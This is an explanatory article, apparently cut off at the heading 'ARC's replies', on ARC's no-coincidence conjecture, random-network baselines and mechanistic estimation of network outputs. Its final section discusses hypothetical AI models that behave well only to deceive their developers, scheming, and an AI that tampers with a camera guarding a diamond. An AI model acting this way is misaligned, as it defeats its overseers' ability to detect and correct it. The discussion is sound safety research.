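*A Mike's-Eye View* suggests that the right measure will be some form of complexity that takes running time into account, or a related idea called sophistication. Informally, the sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks typical. A random string has almost no sophistication, because it is typical of the set of all strings. For a circuit with 80 untouched wires, the set would be all circuits that don't touch those wires.

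The post's main example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed specify the network completely in very few bits, but recovering the network from them requires repeating the training. Perhaps the best advice would be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The post calls these ideas half-baked and says that a continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag".

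### Can a coincidence have no reason?

Some critics doubt the general principle. One reader of the center's post called it almost certainly false, citing Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some fairly short statements have only astronomically long proofs. The same reader noted that some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time and then break. For instance, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is too high for every x checked so far, but is known to be too low for some x below 10^317. The reader argued that if both things can happen, it would be an enormous coincidence if they never happened together.

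The center replied that a reason need not be a proof. Its example is Chebyshev's bias, the tendency for primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand why this happens. The evenly balanced quantity counts the squares of odd primes as well as the primes, and these squares all leave remainder 1, so the primes alone tend to favor remainder 3. When the center published its post, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

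The reader was not persuaded, because any system of heuristic arguments would have limits like those Gödel found for proofs. But the conjecture does not require the verifier to recognise all mathematical truths. For example, a circuit could read its input as a proof in some formal system and have a hit only if the input proves a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the circuit has property P, though there may be no short proof of this. The verifier can accept the circuit anyway, because a circuit built to check proofs looks nothing like a random one.

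A related objection draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what many simple systems do is to run them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton has not stopped after 15,000 steps, there may be no deeper reason why. On this view, most true statements also lack a deeper reason, and mathematicians rarely notice because they study the unusually elegant ones.

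Hilton answers by comparing how unlikely a fact is with how many bits it takes to state it. A fact needs a reason only when n bits pick out an event whose probability is far below 2^(−n), so that one would not expect to find it among the 2^n possibilities. The automaton's failure to stop doesn't meet this standard, because not stopping is fairly common.

By the earlier calculation, we should not expect any of the center's circuits with n = 16 to have property P by pure luck. Adding the expected numbers for all larger n barely changes this, so even the many chances across circuit sizes don't make a lucky case likely. However, the calculation relies on the naive estimate, so it applies only to circuits that behave like random permutations, while the conjecture also covers circuits that do not.

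Hilton also distinguishes the principle from ordinary induction. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would predict that the pattern continues. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, which might or might not apply to later digits. If the pattern continued for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct but the principle would be false.

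Some doubts apply to heuristic arguments in general. Any such argument relies on assuming that certain quantities are independent, and it is not obvious that there is a correct default assumption. It is also unclear why a single formal language should cover both statistical estimates and logical proofs. Circuits give some reason to combine them. One circuit might have property P because of a theorem in number theory, and another because it leaves 80 wires untouched and by chance behaves as needed on the rest, and the verifier has to accept both. The verifier does not need the correct default assumption, since the conjecture only constrains which circuits it accepts.

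*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a former researcher at the center, calls the principle dubious but "at least somewhat plausibly true". The author is much more pessimistic about writing down a formal language for heuristic arguments. Mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time, but no one has produced a formal language for them. The center's researchers looked for simple explanations of many famous theorems and conjectures, and usually found them. The author was not convinced that they had found one for the Basel problem, which shows that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or for Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a number as a sum of four squares.

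The author considers the Hadamard conjecture more worrying. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but the center could not find a simple argument for it. The obvious heuristic argument, which treats each pair of rows as independent, wrongly suggests that there are no Hadamard matrices of size 16, because it gives an expected number of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. They do exist, because a simple construction doubles the size of any Hadamard matrix. That explains the sizes that are powers of two, but nobody at the center knew of a simple reason for every multiple of four. The author concludes that the center is committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

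A failure of this kind would be evidence against the general principle, but it would leave the conjecture about circuits open. The center's leaders remain confident about the principle. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director describes two bets behind its research: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. The director thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than a 50% chance. The conjecture about circuits is relevant only to the first bet, since it does not require anyone to find the advice.

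### Asking for fewer mistakes

The conjecture lets the verifier accept up to 1% of random circuits. This way of weakening NP = coNP, which the center thought was new, has an older general form. *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (Hirsch and Itsykson, 2009) defined heuristic proof systems, which have a proof for every true statement but may also accept proofs of a small share of random false ones. The share must be below 1/d for a number d that the user chooses, and the running time may grow polynomially with d.

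Eric Neyman, who wrote the center's post, called the 99% figure a somewhat lazy way to state an interesting conjecture without claiming too much. Neyman suspects that a verifier could do much better, wrongly accepting only an exponentially small share of circuits. In March 2025, the computer scientist Glauber De Bona tried to show that the original conjecture implies a stronger version. The method uses a reduction to turn each circuit into a second one and requires the verifier to accept both.

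The method depends on an assumption that De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity. Let L be any NP problem whose "yes" cases are at most 1% of the circuits that lack property P. In the argument, L contains the verifier's current mistakes, and the reduction f turns only these into circuits with a hit. The assumption is that for some such f and a random C in L, f(C) falls outside L with probability at least δ, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The share of mistakes after m rounds is then at most

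0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

With δ = ½, it takes 14 rounds to bring ε, the permitted share of mistakes, below one in a million. If each reduction squares the length of its input, every round doubles the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time. A verifier that started with linear running time would then have a bound of about s^16,384 after 14 rounds, where s is the size of the circuit. This is still a polynomial, but its exponent grows as a power of 1/ε.

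De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable, because passing through other NP problems on the way should remove whatever the mistakes had in common. The compression argument gives a reason to doubt it. If f makes circuits longer, as standard reductions do, then f(C) has a short description, because one can specify it by giving C and applying f. A verifier that accepts short descriptions will therefore accept f(C) whenever f runs within the verifier's time limit, and the extra round will catch no mistakes. For such a verifier, the assumption can hold only if some reduction is slow or barely lengthens its input.

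A simpler way for that verifier to make fewer mistakes is to require the advice to save more bits. Requiring a saving of k bits keeps the share of mistakes below 2^(1−k). For large n, every circuit with property P has a description that saves many bits if decoding time is unlimited. An exponentially small share of mistakes is therefore plausible if such descriptions can be decoded quickly.

The possible versions of the conjecture differ in how many mistakes they allow and in how the cost may grow.

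| Share of random circuits wrongly accepted | Permitted cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | polynomial in the circuit's size | the original conjecture |
| any fixed ε | polynomial, but possibly exponential in 1/ε | follows from the original if Reduction-Regularity holds |
| 1/d, for every d | polynomial in the size and d | the form that Hirsch and Itsykson defined |
| exponentially small in n | polynomial | Neyman suspects it is true |
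| none | polynomial | equivalent to NP = coNP |

The last row limits how efficient amplification can be. For n = 10, a verifier that wrongly accepts a share ε of circuits below 2^(−21,306) makes no mistakes, because even one circuit would be a larger share than that. In the comments on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Neyman pointed out that if the resources needed grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), it would be feasible to make ε this small, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. De Bona had suggested that a stronger form of Reduction-Regularity might give such slow growth, but conceded that this also requires an optimistic assumption about the reductions. Neyman thought it unlikely that the conjecture could easily be shown to be equivalent to NP = coNP.

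### What a counterexample would need

Refuting the conjecture requires showing that every verifier within the 1% limit fails to accept some circuits with property P for arbitrarily large n. The circuits can differ between verifiers, but they must have no short proof of P that the verifier could check and no other rare feature that advice could reveal.

It is fairly easy to find circuits with properties that probably have no short proof. For example, a random logical formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses of three conditions each is almost certainly unsatisfiable, because the expected number of assignments that satisfy it is about 10^-28. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that in resolution, a standard proof system, proofs that such formulas are unsatisfiable almost always grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even without a short proof, the formula's unsatisfiability is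 no coincidence, since nearly all formulas with so many clauses are unsatisfiable.

Turning the formula into a reversible circuit gives a circuit with property P and about 4,000 Toffoli gates, some with NOT gates around them. Although this seems closer to a counterexample, because random circuits have property P only by coincidence, the verifier can accept the circuit without any information about the formula. It can do so because a circuit of 4,000 such gates is very unusual, as only 12 of the 40,320 bijections on three bits flip one wire for a single combination of values on the other two.

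Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025), in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, give a stronger reason to expect circuits without short proofs. They study programs that turn a short seed into a longer string. Most long strings are not outputs of such a program, but it may be hard to prove that a particular string is not an output. Under a cryptographic assumption, they show that for every proof system there is a program for which no string has a short proof that it is not an output. One can translate any such statement into a circuit with property P, as with a logical formula, but the circuit would again look nothing like a random one.

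They assume that demi-bits generators exist. These generators also turn short seeds into longer strings, and by definition no small verifier with advice can accept a substantial share of random strings while rejecting every output of the generator. According to *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness* (2023), it is an open question whether any exist.

A counterexample to the conjecture needs protection in the opposite direction, against a verifier that must accept every special string and reject most random ones. For the outputs of a generator, this is easy, because the seed can serve as advice. The same applies to any efficient process that produces only circuits with property P. A verifier can take the process's random choices as advice, rerun the process, and check that the result is the given circuit. It will then accept every circuit the process can produce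 and reject most random circuits, because only a tiny share of all circuits have P. So no single process of this kind can refute the conjecture, however well it disguises its circuits.

A commenter on the center's post argued that no counterexample can ever be proven, because a proof that each circuit in some family has property P could itself serve as the advice. The reply was that this rules out only constructive refutations, because someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to identify it.

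As explained earlier, any refutation of the conjecture would also prove that NP differs from coNP. Complexity theorists have long tried and failed to prove this, so the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

The conjecture may also be unprovable. If it is true, the center expects it to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. The center still thinks researchers could find a specific verifier that probably works. Someone could then test that verifier on new circuits with property P. If it rejected even one of them whatever advice it was given, that verifier would be wrong, though another might still work.

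## Random neural networks as an alternative baseline

Reversible circuits stand in for the neural networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked which random neural networks could replace these circuits. A suitable network needs nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so that simple counting gives the probability of a coincidence.

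The networks here pass a list of n numbers through a series of layers, each with n neurons. A neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the total. Two common activations are ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0, and tanh, which squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of layers. In a random network, the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, as they usually are before training.

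Dunbar and Aaronson found that a wide, deep random network has nearly independent outputs exactly when its activation function σ is nonlinear and averages zero over standard Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU does not, because its average is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, but subtracting that constant from its output makes it meet the condition.

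### The correlation map

The total at each neuron is the sum of many small random contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian over the random choice of weights. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the inputs and weights so that its variance is 1 in every layer. For a pair of inputs, the only quantity left to follow is the correlation k between the two totals at the same neuron. One more layer changes k to

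C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation k.

Hermite polynomials make this map easy to understand. The first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. The average of He_i(z₁)He_j(z₂) is zero if i and j differ, and j! k^j if they are equal. Writing σ as a sum of terms a_j He_j therefore gives

C(k) = w₀ + w₁k + w₂k² + …, with w_j = j! a_j² / E[σ(z)²].

None of the coefficients w_j is negative, and they add up to 1. The first one, w₀, is the squared average of σ divided by the average of σ². If σ has a non-zero average, then C(0) = w₀ is positive, so even uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. If the average is zero, w₀ disappears and

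|C(k)| ≤ |k| × (w₁ + (1 − w₁)|k|).

For a nonlinear σ, w₁ is less than 1, so every layer shrinks any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. A linear σ has w₁ = 1 and never changes the correlation.

For ReLU the map is

C(k) = (√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)) / π.

Shifting ReLU to have mean zero subtracts 1/π from this and divides the result by 1 − 1/π. The table shows the results of applying the maps repeatedly to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

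| Layers applied | ReLU | ReLU shifted to mean zero | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Deep ReLU networks treat nearly all inputs alike, which is also the flaw of the random Boolean circuits that ARC rejected. The correlation between inputs approaches 1 slowly, with a gap that shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the depth. Correlations in the other two networks eventually decay exponentially, by about 27% per layer for the shifted ReLU and 7% for tanh.

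Dunbar and Aaronson also proved that, for every nonlinear activation, correlations that start strictly between −1 and 1 converge to a single limit between 0 and 1. The slope of C at k = 1 determines whether that limit is 1. If the slope is at most 1, as it is for ReLU, small differences between inputs do not grow and the correlation rises to 1. If the slope is greater than 1, similar inputs move apart and their correlation falls to a lower limit, which is zero only if σ has mean zero.

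### How wide the network has to be

These calculations describe an infinitely wide network. For a finite width n, Dunbar and Aaronson use an expansion in powers of 1/n, developed by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, and keep only the first correction. They assume without proof that the terms of order 1/n² and smaller stay small. The first correction can also grow with depth. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth to keep this correction as small as the decaying correlations.

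A network of width n can have a depth of only about log n. This is still enough to separate similar inputs, because the number of layers needed also grows in proportion to log n. For example, two lists of 1,000 entries, each 1 or −1, that differ in one place have a correlation of 0.998. In a tanh network, the gap of 0.002 between this correlation and 1 grows by about 18% per layer at first, so it takes roughly 40 layers to become large.

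The larger disadvantage is that the theorem guarantees only polynomially small dependence between the outputs of polynomial-size networks, whereas Gay and colleagues' results guarantee exponentially small dependence for polynomial-size reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson note that networks may need exponential width to match this.

### A conjecture about networks

Dunbar and Aaronson restate ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. In their version, the rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. They leave the verifier's task unchanged and take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

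As written, it has a counting problem. The table compares it with property P for reversible circuits on 3n wires, where a hit is again an input that breaks the property.

| | Property P | The network property |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | 2^(2n) | 2^n |
| A hit | the output ends in n zeros | all n outputs are negative |
| Chance that a given input is a hit | 2^(−n) | 2^(−n) |
| Expected number of hits | 2^n | 1 |
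| Naive chance of no hits | e^(−2^n) | about 37% |

The network property is therefore not rare, for the same reason that ARC could not use circuits with only 2n wires. This objection does not require independence between inputs. Changing the sign of any last-layer neuron's weights gives an equally likely network, so each of the 2^n patterns of output signs has the same chance of being produced by no input. The probability of the property therefore equals the average share of patterns that no input produces. A random function from 2^n inputs to 2^n patterns misses about 37% of them, and one that tends to send similar inputs to the same pattern misses more. Unless random networks give almost every input its own pattern, a verifier that accepts every network with the property must exceed the 1% limit.

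The remedy is to use fewer outputs. If a hit requires only the first n/2 outputs to be negative, the expected number of hits is 2^(n/2), and the naive chance of having none falls to e^(−2^(n/2)). For n = 20 this is about 1 in 10^445, the same as for property P with n = 10.

Tanh networks without constant terms would still differ from circuits in one way, because negating the input exactly negates the output. The outputs for opposite inputs x and −x are therefore completely dependent. The theorem excludes such pairs of inputs, but the conjecture's list consists of them.

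### Matching the accuracy of sampling

A network's average output is easier to study than an event that should never happen, and one can measure an estimate's accuracy. In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around estimating average outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states a new goal, called the matching sampling principle. It holds that understanding a computation's structure should let one estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs does.

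The principle concerns a program M with learned parameters θ, and it uses sampling as the standard for estimating M's average output. Running M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. According to the principle, every such M has a good estimator. For every θ, there must be an explanation, not much longer than θ itself, that lets this estimator match sampling's error in about the same time. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it derives its answer from the structure of M and does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

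ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program with n input bits has an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the program on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because the runs show the output for only those 100 inputs and give no reason to expect the same output for the others. If the program does always output 1, there should be an explanation that the estimator can use to reach the right answer.

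Another of ARC's examples is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, where a naive argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. One possible reason for it is that several gates share an input. For instance, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are random bits, treating "x₁ and x₂" as independent of "x₂ and x₃" gives a probability of 1/16 that both hold, but the true value is 1/8. Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the 49% is due to chance, so the explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination.

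A simple version of the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could just contain the average. ARC therefore gives M an extra random input, the context, which the explanation cannot depend on. The estimator must match sampling on average over contexts.

This also shows why random networks need no advice string. All their weights belong to the context, so an explanation has no learned parameters to describe. Some random networks have unusual structure, such as two nearly identical neurons, but they are too rare to affect the average error much. The no-coincidence conjecture is stricter because its verifier must accept every circuit with property P, including those that almost never arise at random.

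The principle also requires less of explanations, because the estimator does not have to check them. In 2026 *Returning to ARC* described a stronger conjecture, that for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve in accuracy faster with computing time than estimates from the best empirical method.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main success so far is with wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the kind of network described above. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output over random Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input. The method takes the weights of one particular network and averages over its inputs, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson fix the inputs and average over the weights.

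Most of the experiments use ReLU. With the standard scaling, a neuron's total in the first layer has mean 0 and variance about 2. After ReLU, the mean is about 0.56 and the variance about 0.68. A neuron in the next layer adds up these values with random weights, so its total typically has a mean over inputs of about 0.8 in absolute value and a variance of about 1.4. The mean therefore accounts for about 32% of the total's mean square. This matches C(0) for ReLU, because the correlation between unrelated inputs comes from the part of the total that is the same for all inputs.

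With a zero-mean activation, that shared part fades with depth and the average output approaches zero. For tanh without constant terms, symmetry makes the average exactly zero, so Wu and colleagues added random constants to make the problem worth solving. Estimating averages is thus most interesting in the networks that Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem excludes.

The estimation method, cumulant propagation, follows summary statistics through the network. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure departures from it. The version that stops at second order works as follows:

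1. Start with means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0 for the inputs.
2. Use the weights to calculate the means, variances and covariances of the next layer's totals. This step adds no error.
3. Treat each total as Gaussian and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the probabilities that their two totals are positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, then use the weights of the final layer to get the average outputs.

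Versions that keep higher-order cumulants update them using Hermite expansions of the activation function. If K is the highest order kept, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows.

Getting this rate required care with terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons is only about 1/√n, so a rough approximation does little harm, but a neuron's variance does not shrink with n, so the same approximation leaves an error that persists as n grows. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the repeated-neuron terms separately, and for odd K they also keep one extra number that summarises the next order. When they removed these two corrections, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

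For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, they proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most about 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so their algorithm is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants.

In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues compared the errors of their algorithms and of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. They used about 17 billion random inputs per network to estimate the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithms had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling, and with four they had about 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. These comparisons do not measure running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms are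 often slower than sampling in practice, though their code is not optimised.

The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's total exceeds 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every method they compared it with for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

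### Deep networks still favour sampling

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with the number of hidden layers L as (L/n)^K, whereas the error from sampling does not grow with depth in this way. To find better methods, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest in 2026 to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed amount of computation. In ARC's announcement, the organisers said they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

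According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and its best methods were mostly variations of sampling. The organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the second phase to make cumulant methods more competitive. The second phase closed to submissions in October.

A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. Errors in the means barely shrink from layer to layer, so they accumulate. Under the correlation map, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.97 after 32 ReLU layers. The output therefore hardly varies and a few samples give a good average, which may be another reason that sampling does well.

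One entrant used propagation to correct the sampled averages, which reduced their variance by a factor of 2.4. Others replaced random inputs with 66,048 carefully spaced directions, but this still relies on the tested inputs representing the untested ones, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. The survey covers only published methods, and the leaders published nothing, so a better mechanistic algorithm may already exist.

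### Products of random factors

ARC has also matched sampling on problems that do not involve deep networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers averages of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x)],

where c₁ to c_k are random but known, and the average is over x. If each factor is 1 when x satisfies a random logical clause and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.

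A clause with three conditions on different variables is true for 7/8 of assignments, so the naive estimate of the fraction that satisfy all k clauses is (7/8)^k, which gives about 5 trillion satisfying assignments for 100 variables and 300 clauses. Shared variables change the answer. For example, "a or b or c" and "a or d or e" are both true with probability 25/32, slightly more than the 49/64 that independence would give, because both clauses are true whenever a is true.

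Tracking every such connection exactly would take exponentially long. ARC's algorithms multiply in one factor at a time and simplify the result after each step. They calculate which features of the partial product are likely to matter most after the remaining random factors are multiplied in, and keep those. The same approach estimates the share of directions that lie on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the origin. Here the algorithm replaces the partial product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation, and works in the Hermite basis to reduce the computation required.

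The planes give a version of the all-negative property for a single-layer network, since an output is negative when the input lies on one side of a plane. The algorithm estimates how often all k outputs are negative, but it cannot determine whether this ever happens for a particular list of inputs.

ARC reports that its methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random planes and random logical formulas. The methods are further behind for permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. The problem is trivial for matrices of 1s and −1s, because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated and zero is already a good estimate.

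### Estimating averages for a reversible circuit

A random reversible circuit is a similar case, in which the chance value is usually the best starting estimate. The average of any single output bit is exactly half, because the circuit computes a permutation. The share of inputs for which the circuit preserves the first bit can differ from half, but for a random permutation on 30 wires the standard deviation is only about 0.0015 percentage points. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation on pairs of inputs, sampling would need about a billion runs to be as accurate as answering "half".

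Running the circuit can still improve the estimate slightly. ARC allows a mechanistic estimator to choose inputs at random, as long as it draws no conclusions about the inputs it has not tried. If it tries m inputs on 30 wires and the circuit preserves the first bit for a of them, its estimate becomes

½ + (a − m/2) / 2^30.

Suppose the circuit preserves the bit for 530 of 1,000 inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 53%, while this formula gives 50.000003%. For an ordinary random circuit, the formula's estimate is almost certainly much closer to the true percentage. No known analysis of the gates predicts the remaining error, so the only way to remove it is to run the circuit on every remaining input.

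If no gate touches the first wire, though, the true share is 100%, and an estimator without advice would do much worse than sampling. Such circuits are too rare to affect the average error over random circuits, but to be accurate on a particular one, the estimator needs advice that the wire is untouched.

Smaller deviations can also need an explanation. ARC's suggested model with 30 wires contains at most about 10^6,414 circuits. If the share of inputs whose first bit is preserved varied across these circuits as it does across independent random permutations, the highest share would be about 50.3%. Each circuit would have about a 1 in 10^93,000 chance of reaching 51%, so we would not expect any of them to reach it. About 10,000 samples are enough to suspect such a deviation, and the matching sampling principle implies that it has an explanation.

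The principle does not imply the same for property P. When n is large, no practical number of samples can distinguish the chance value for the share of hits, 2^(−n), from 0. An estimator can therefore match sampling by returning the chance value even when the circuit has no hits.

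## How trained networks differ from random circuits

Unlike random circuits and random networks, the networks ARC ultimately wants to explain have been trained. Training changes what there is to explain and makes the task easier in some respects.

### Weights chosen by gradient descent

Most training uses gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. A trained network can therefore have structure anywhere. A random circuit with property P is much less constrained. For instance, a wire that always flips restricts only one gate in each layer, and the other gates can be anything. This difference makes trained networks harder to explain, and ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

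Methods designed for random networks may not work well on this structure. Wu and colleagues used their method to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. They ran gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the average error, rather than on errors measured on samples, as is usual. The training worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks and the smaller network became less random as it learned. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part.

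Low loss also doesn't determine how a network works. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. An explanation therefore has to describe the particular network. It may also have to account for misleading structure, because training, unlike the random selection of gates, rewards weights that look good to the developers and possibly weights that fool them.

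Training narrows the range of cases. The circuit conjecture covers every circuit with property P, including any designed to defeat the verifier. An estimator for trained networks could be useful if it were accurate on average over the networks a given training procedure produces.

### Low loss shows up in samples

It is much easier to notice that there is something to explain in a trained network than in the hardest circuits. Low loss is an average, so a few samples are enough to detect it. If a network chooses between ten answers and gets 95 out of 100 random questions right, the probability of doing that well by guessing is about 4 in 10^88. Property P, by contrast, is a claim about 2^(2n) inputs, and no practical number of samples can confirm it.

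The ease of sampling makes it harder to state a conjecture that requires an explanation. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post, a commenter argued that the center should show that its conjecture about circuits implies the result it actually wants. The commenter sketched such a result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It begins with a computable process that generates random text with much less entropy than uniformly random text, which makes the text partly predictable. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier for which two things are true:

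- For every transformer with low average loss on this text, the verifier accepts some advice of polynomial length.
- For 99% of transformers, it accepts no advice.

The commenter pointed out that the verifier can't ignore the advice and test the transformer on a few texts, because a network with a low average loss might do badly on those few. But a longer list of texts would be enough. Suppose the loss on each text is between 0 and 1, and a network has 1,000 16-bit weights, so there are 2^16,000 possible networks. With a random list of 560,000 texts, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance that even one of these networks has an average loss on the list more than 0.1 away from its true average is below 1 in 10^47. One such list would therefore separate all the networks with low loss from those with clearly higher loss.

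The verifier would have to produce a suitable list for every size of network without making random choices. This is possible under standard assumptions about pseudorandomness if the text is quick to generate. So if random transformers have clearly higher loss, the sketch is probably true for a reason unrelated to explanations. The center abandoned its early conjecture about circuits that always output 1 because it had the same flaw. The matching sampling principle avoids this flaw by requiring a mechanistic estimate to be competitive with sampling.

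Nobody in the discussion derived the transformer conjecture from the one about reversible circuits. The obvious method, rewriting a transformer as a reversible circuit with spare wires, fails because the result looks nothing like a random circuit. The verifier may therefore accept it immediately, without providing any insight into the transformer.

A proof for circuits could still be useful if its advice gave researchers a general language for describing structure, which they could then try on networks. The proof would not provide a baseline for random transformers, a method of finding advice or a way to handle real text. It might not provide the language either, because the conjecture could be true for an unsatisfying reason, which the center thinks is more likely than its being false for one.

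### Approximate computation

Changing one gate in a reversible circuit changes the output for at least a quarter of all inputs, as shown earlier. A small change to a trained network's weights usually changes its outputs only slightly, so an explanation can use approximations. ARC can also test an estimator on a trained network using little compute. It adds enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, then measures the estimator's average error over the noisy versions.

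Many different sets of weights also produce exactly the same function. If a neuron uses ReLU, doubling the weights that lead into it and halving those that lead out leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also preserves the output, and a layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10^13 possible orderings. An investigator can use these symmetries to put a network into a simpler form before analysing it.

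On the other hand, reversible gates keep a uniformly random input uniformly random. The layers of a network map different inputs to the same output and change the distribution, so an estimator has to track these changes.

### Inputs from the world

A circuit's inputs are easy to specify. A circuit on 3n wires can take any string of 3n bits, and property P concerns the strings that end in n zeros. A language model's inputs come from people and have no simple formula, so they are harder to specify. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, thought this was where ARC's programme was most likely to fail.

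In Matolcsi's example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history rather than in the network, so anyone explaining the network has to accept the pattern as a brute fact, or empirical regularity. But if they can also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked to, they will miss a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two cases.

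Matolcsi's second objection is that ARC might put effort into explaining the wrong facts. When Matolcsi worked at ARC, it planned to search for explanations with a limited amount of computation, guided by a score for their quality. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both, a search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the parts of the model that matter for safety.

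Rewarding only explanations of low loss would not solve this, because a model's plan to deceive its developers, like countless harmless details, might have no effect on its loss. A comment in the thread described the problem as getting the search to explain scheming while ignoring the other details that don't affect the loss. ARC considered starting from a slow but reliable detector of catastrophic outputs and working backward to the parts of the model that influence it, but according to Matolcsi, ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

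Explanations that refer to goals cause a related problem. Shoppers can expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and want to stock the shelves. But suppose an AI has to guard a diamond, and the explanation for why a camera always shows the diamond is that the AI is competent and wants the camera to show it. This explanation fits an AI that tampers with the camera as well as it fits one that protects the diamond.

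### ARC's replies

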